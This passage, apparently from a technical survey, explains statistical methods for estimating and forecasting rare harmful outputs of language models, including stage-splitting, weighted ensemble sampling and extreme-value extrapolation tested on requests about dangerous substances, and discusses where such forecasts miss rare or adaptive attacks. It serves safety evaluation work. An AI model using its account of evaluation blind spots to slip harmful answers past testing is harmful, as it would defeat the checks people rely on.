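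Other methods split a rare event into steps. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁸ can be the last of eight stages, each reached from the previous one with probability 0.1, which is easy to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies such stage probabilities to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It also proposes a family of scoring rules for which reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

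### Forecasting beyond the sample

These methods estimate the risk of known queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the risk of the worst query in a much larger set. For each of a few hundred queries, they determine the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour and convert it into the score −ln(−ln p). They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

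Under this assumption, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest p is about 10⁻⁷ among 100 queries and 0.0003 among 1,000. Then −ln p has halved, from 16 to 8. Halving it again for each further tenfold increase gives a highest p of about 2% among 10,000 queries and 14% among 100,000.

Extreme value theory gives some support for the straight line, because the maximum of many independent draws often approaches a Gumbel distribution, whose tail has this form. But the maximum can also approach one of two other distributions, and the theory does not determine how many queries are enough. Jones and colleagues justify their choice by analogy with the scaling laws of language-model training and by checking the forecasts.

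They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but ignores other harmful answers. The straight-line forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

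The forecasts improved with more evaluation queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a smaller test that counted relevant keywords in actual answers, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

A distribution-free bound limits how likely later queries are to exceed the highest risk found in an evaluation but, without further assumptions, not by how much. Suppose we have 900 evaluation queries and 90,000 later ones, all drawn independently from the same distribution. By symmetry, the riskiest of all 90,900 is among the later ones with a probability of 99%, so the highest risk in the evaluation will almost certainly be exceeded. The straight line gives an estimate of how large the later risk will be, but without a guarantee at a stated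 confidence.

The forecast can fail badly if the riskiest queries differ in kind from the rest. Suppose one query in 10,000 always triggers the behaviour, while p stays near one in a million for all others. A sample of 900 queries misses the dangerous kind 91% of the time, and the forecast then reflects only the other queries. Among 90,000 later queries, about nine would trigger the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries, and they point out that real adversaries may adapt to the model's answers. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings of requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. They also split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had at least one version in both sets. The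 test therefore covers new wordings of familiar requests, a much smaller extrapolation than predicting the risk of requests nobody has tried.
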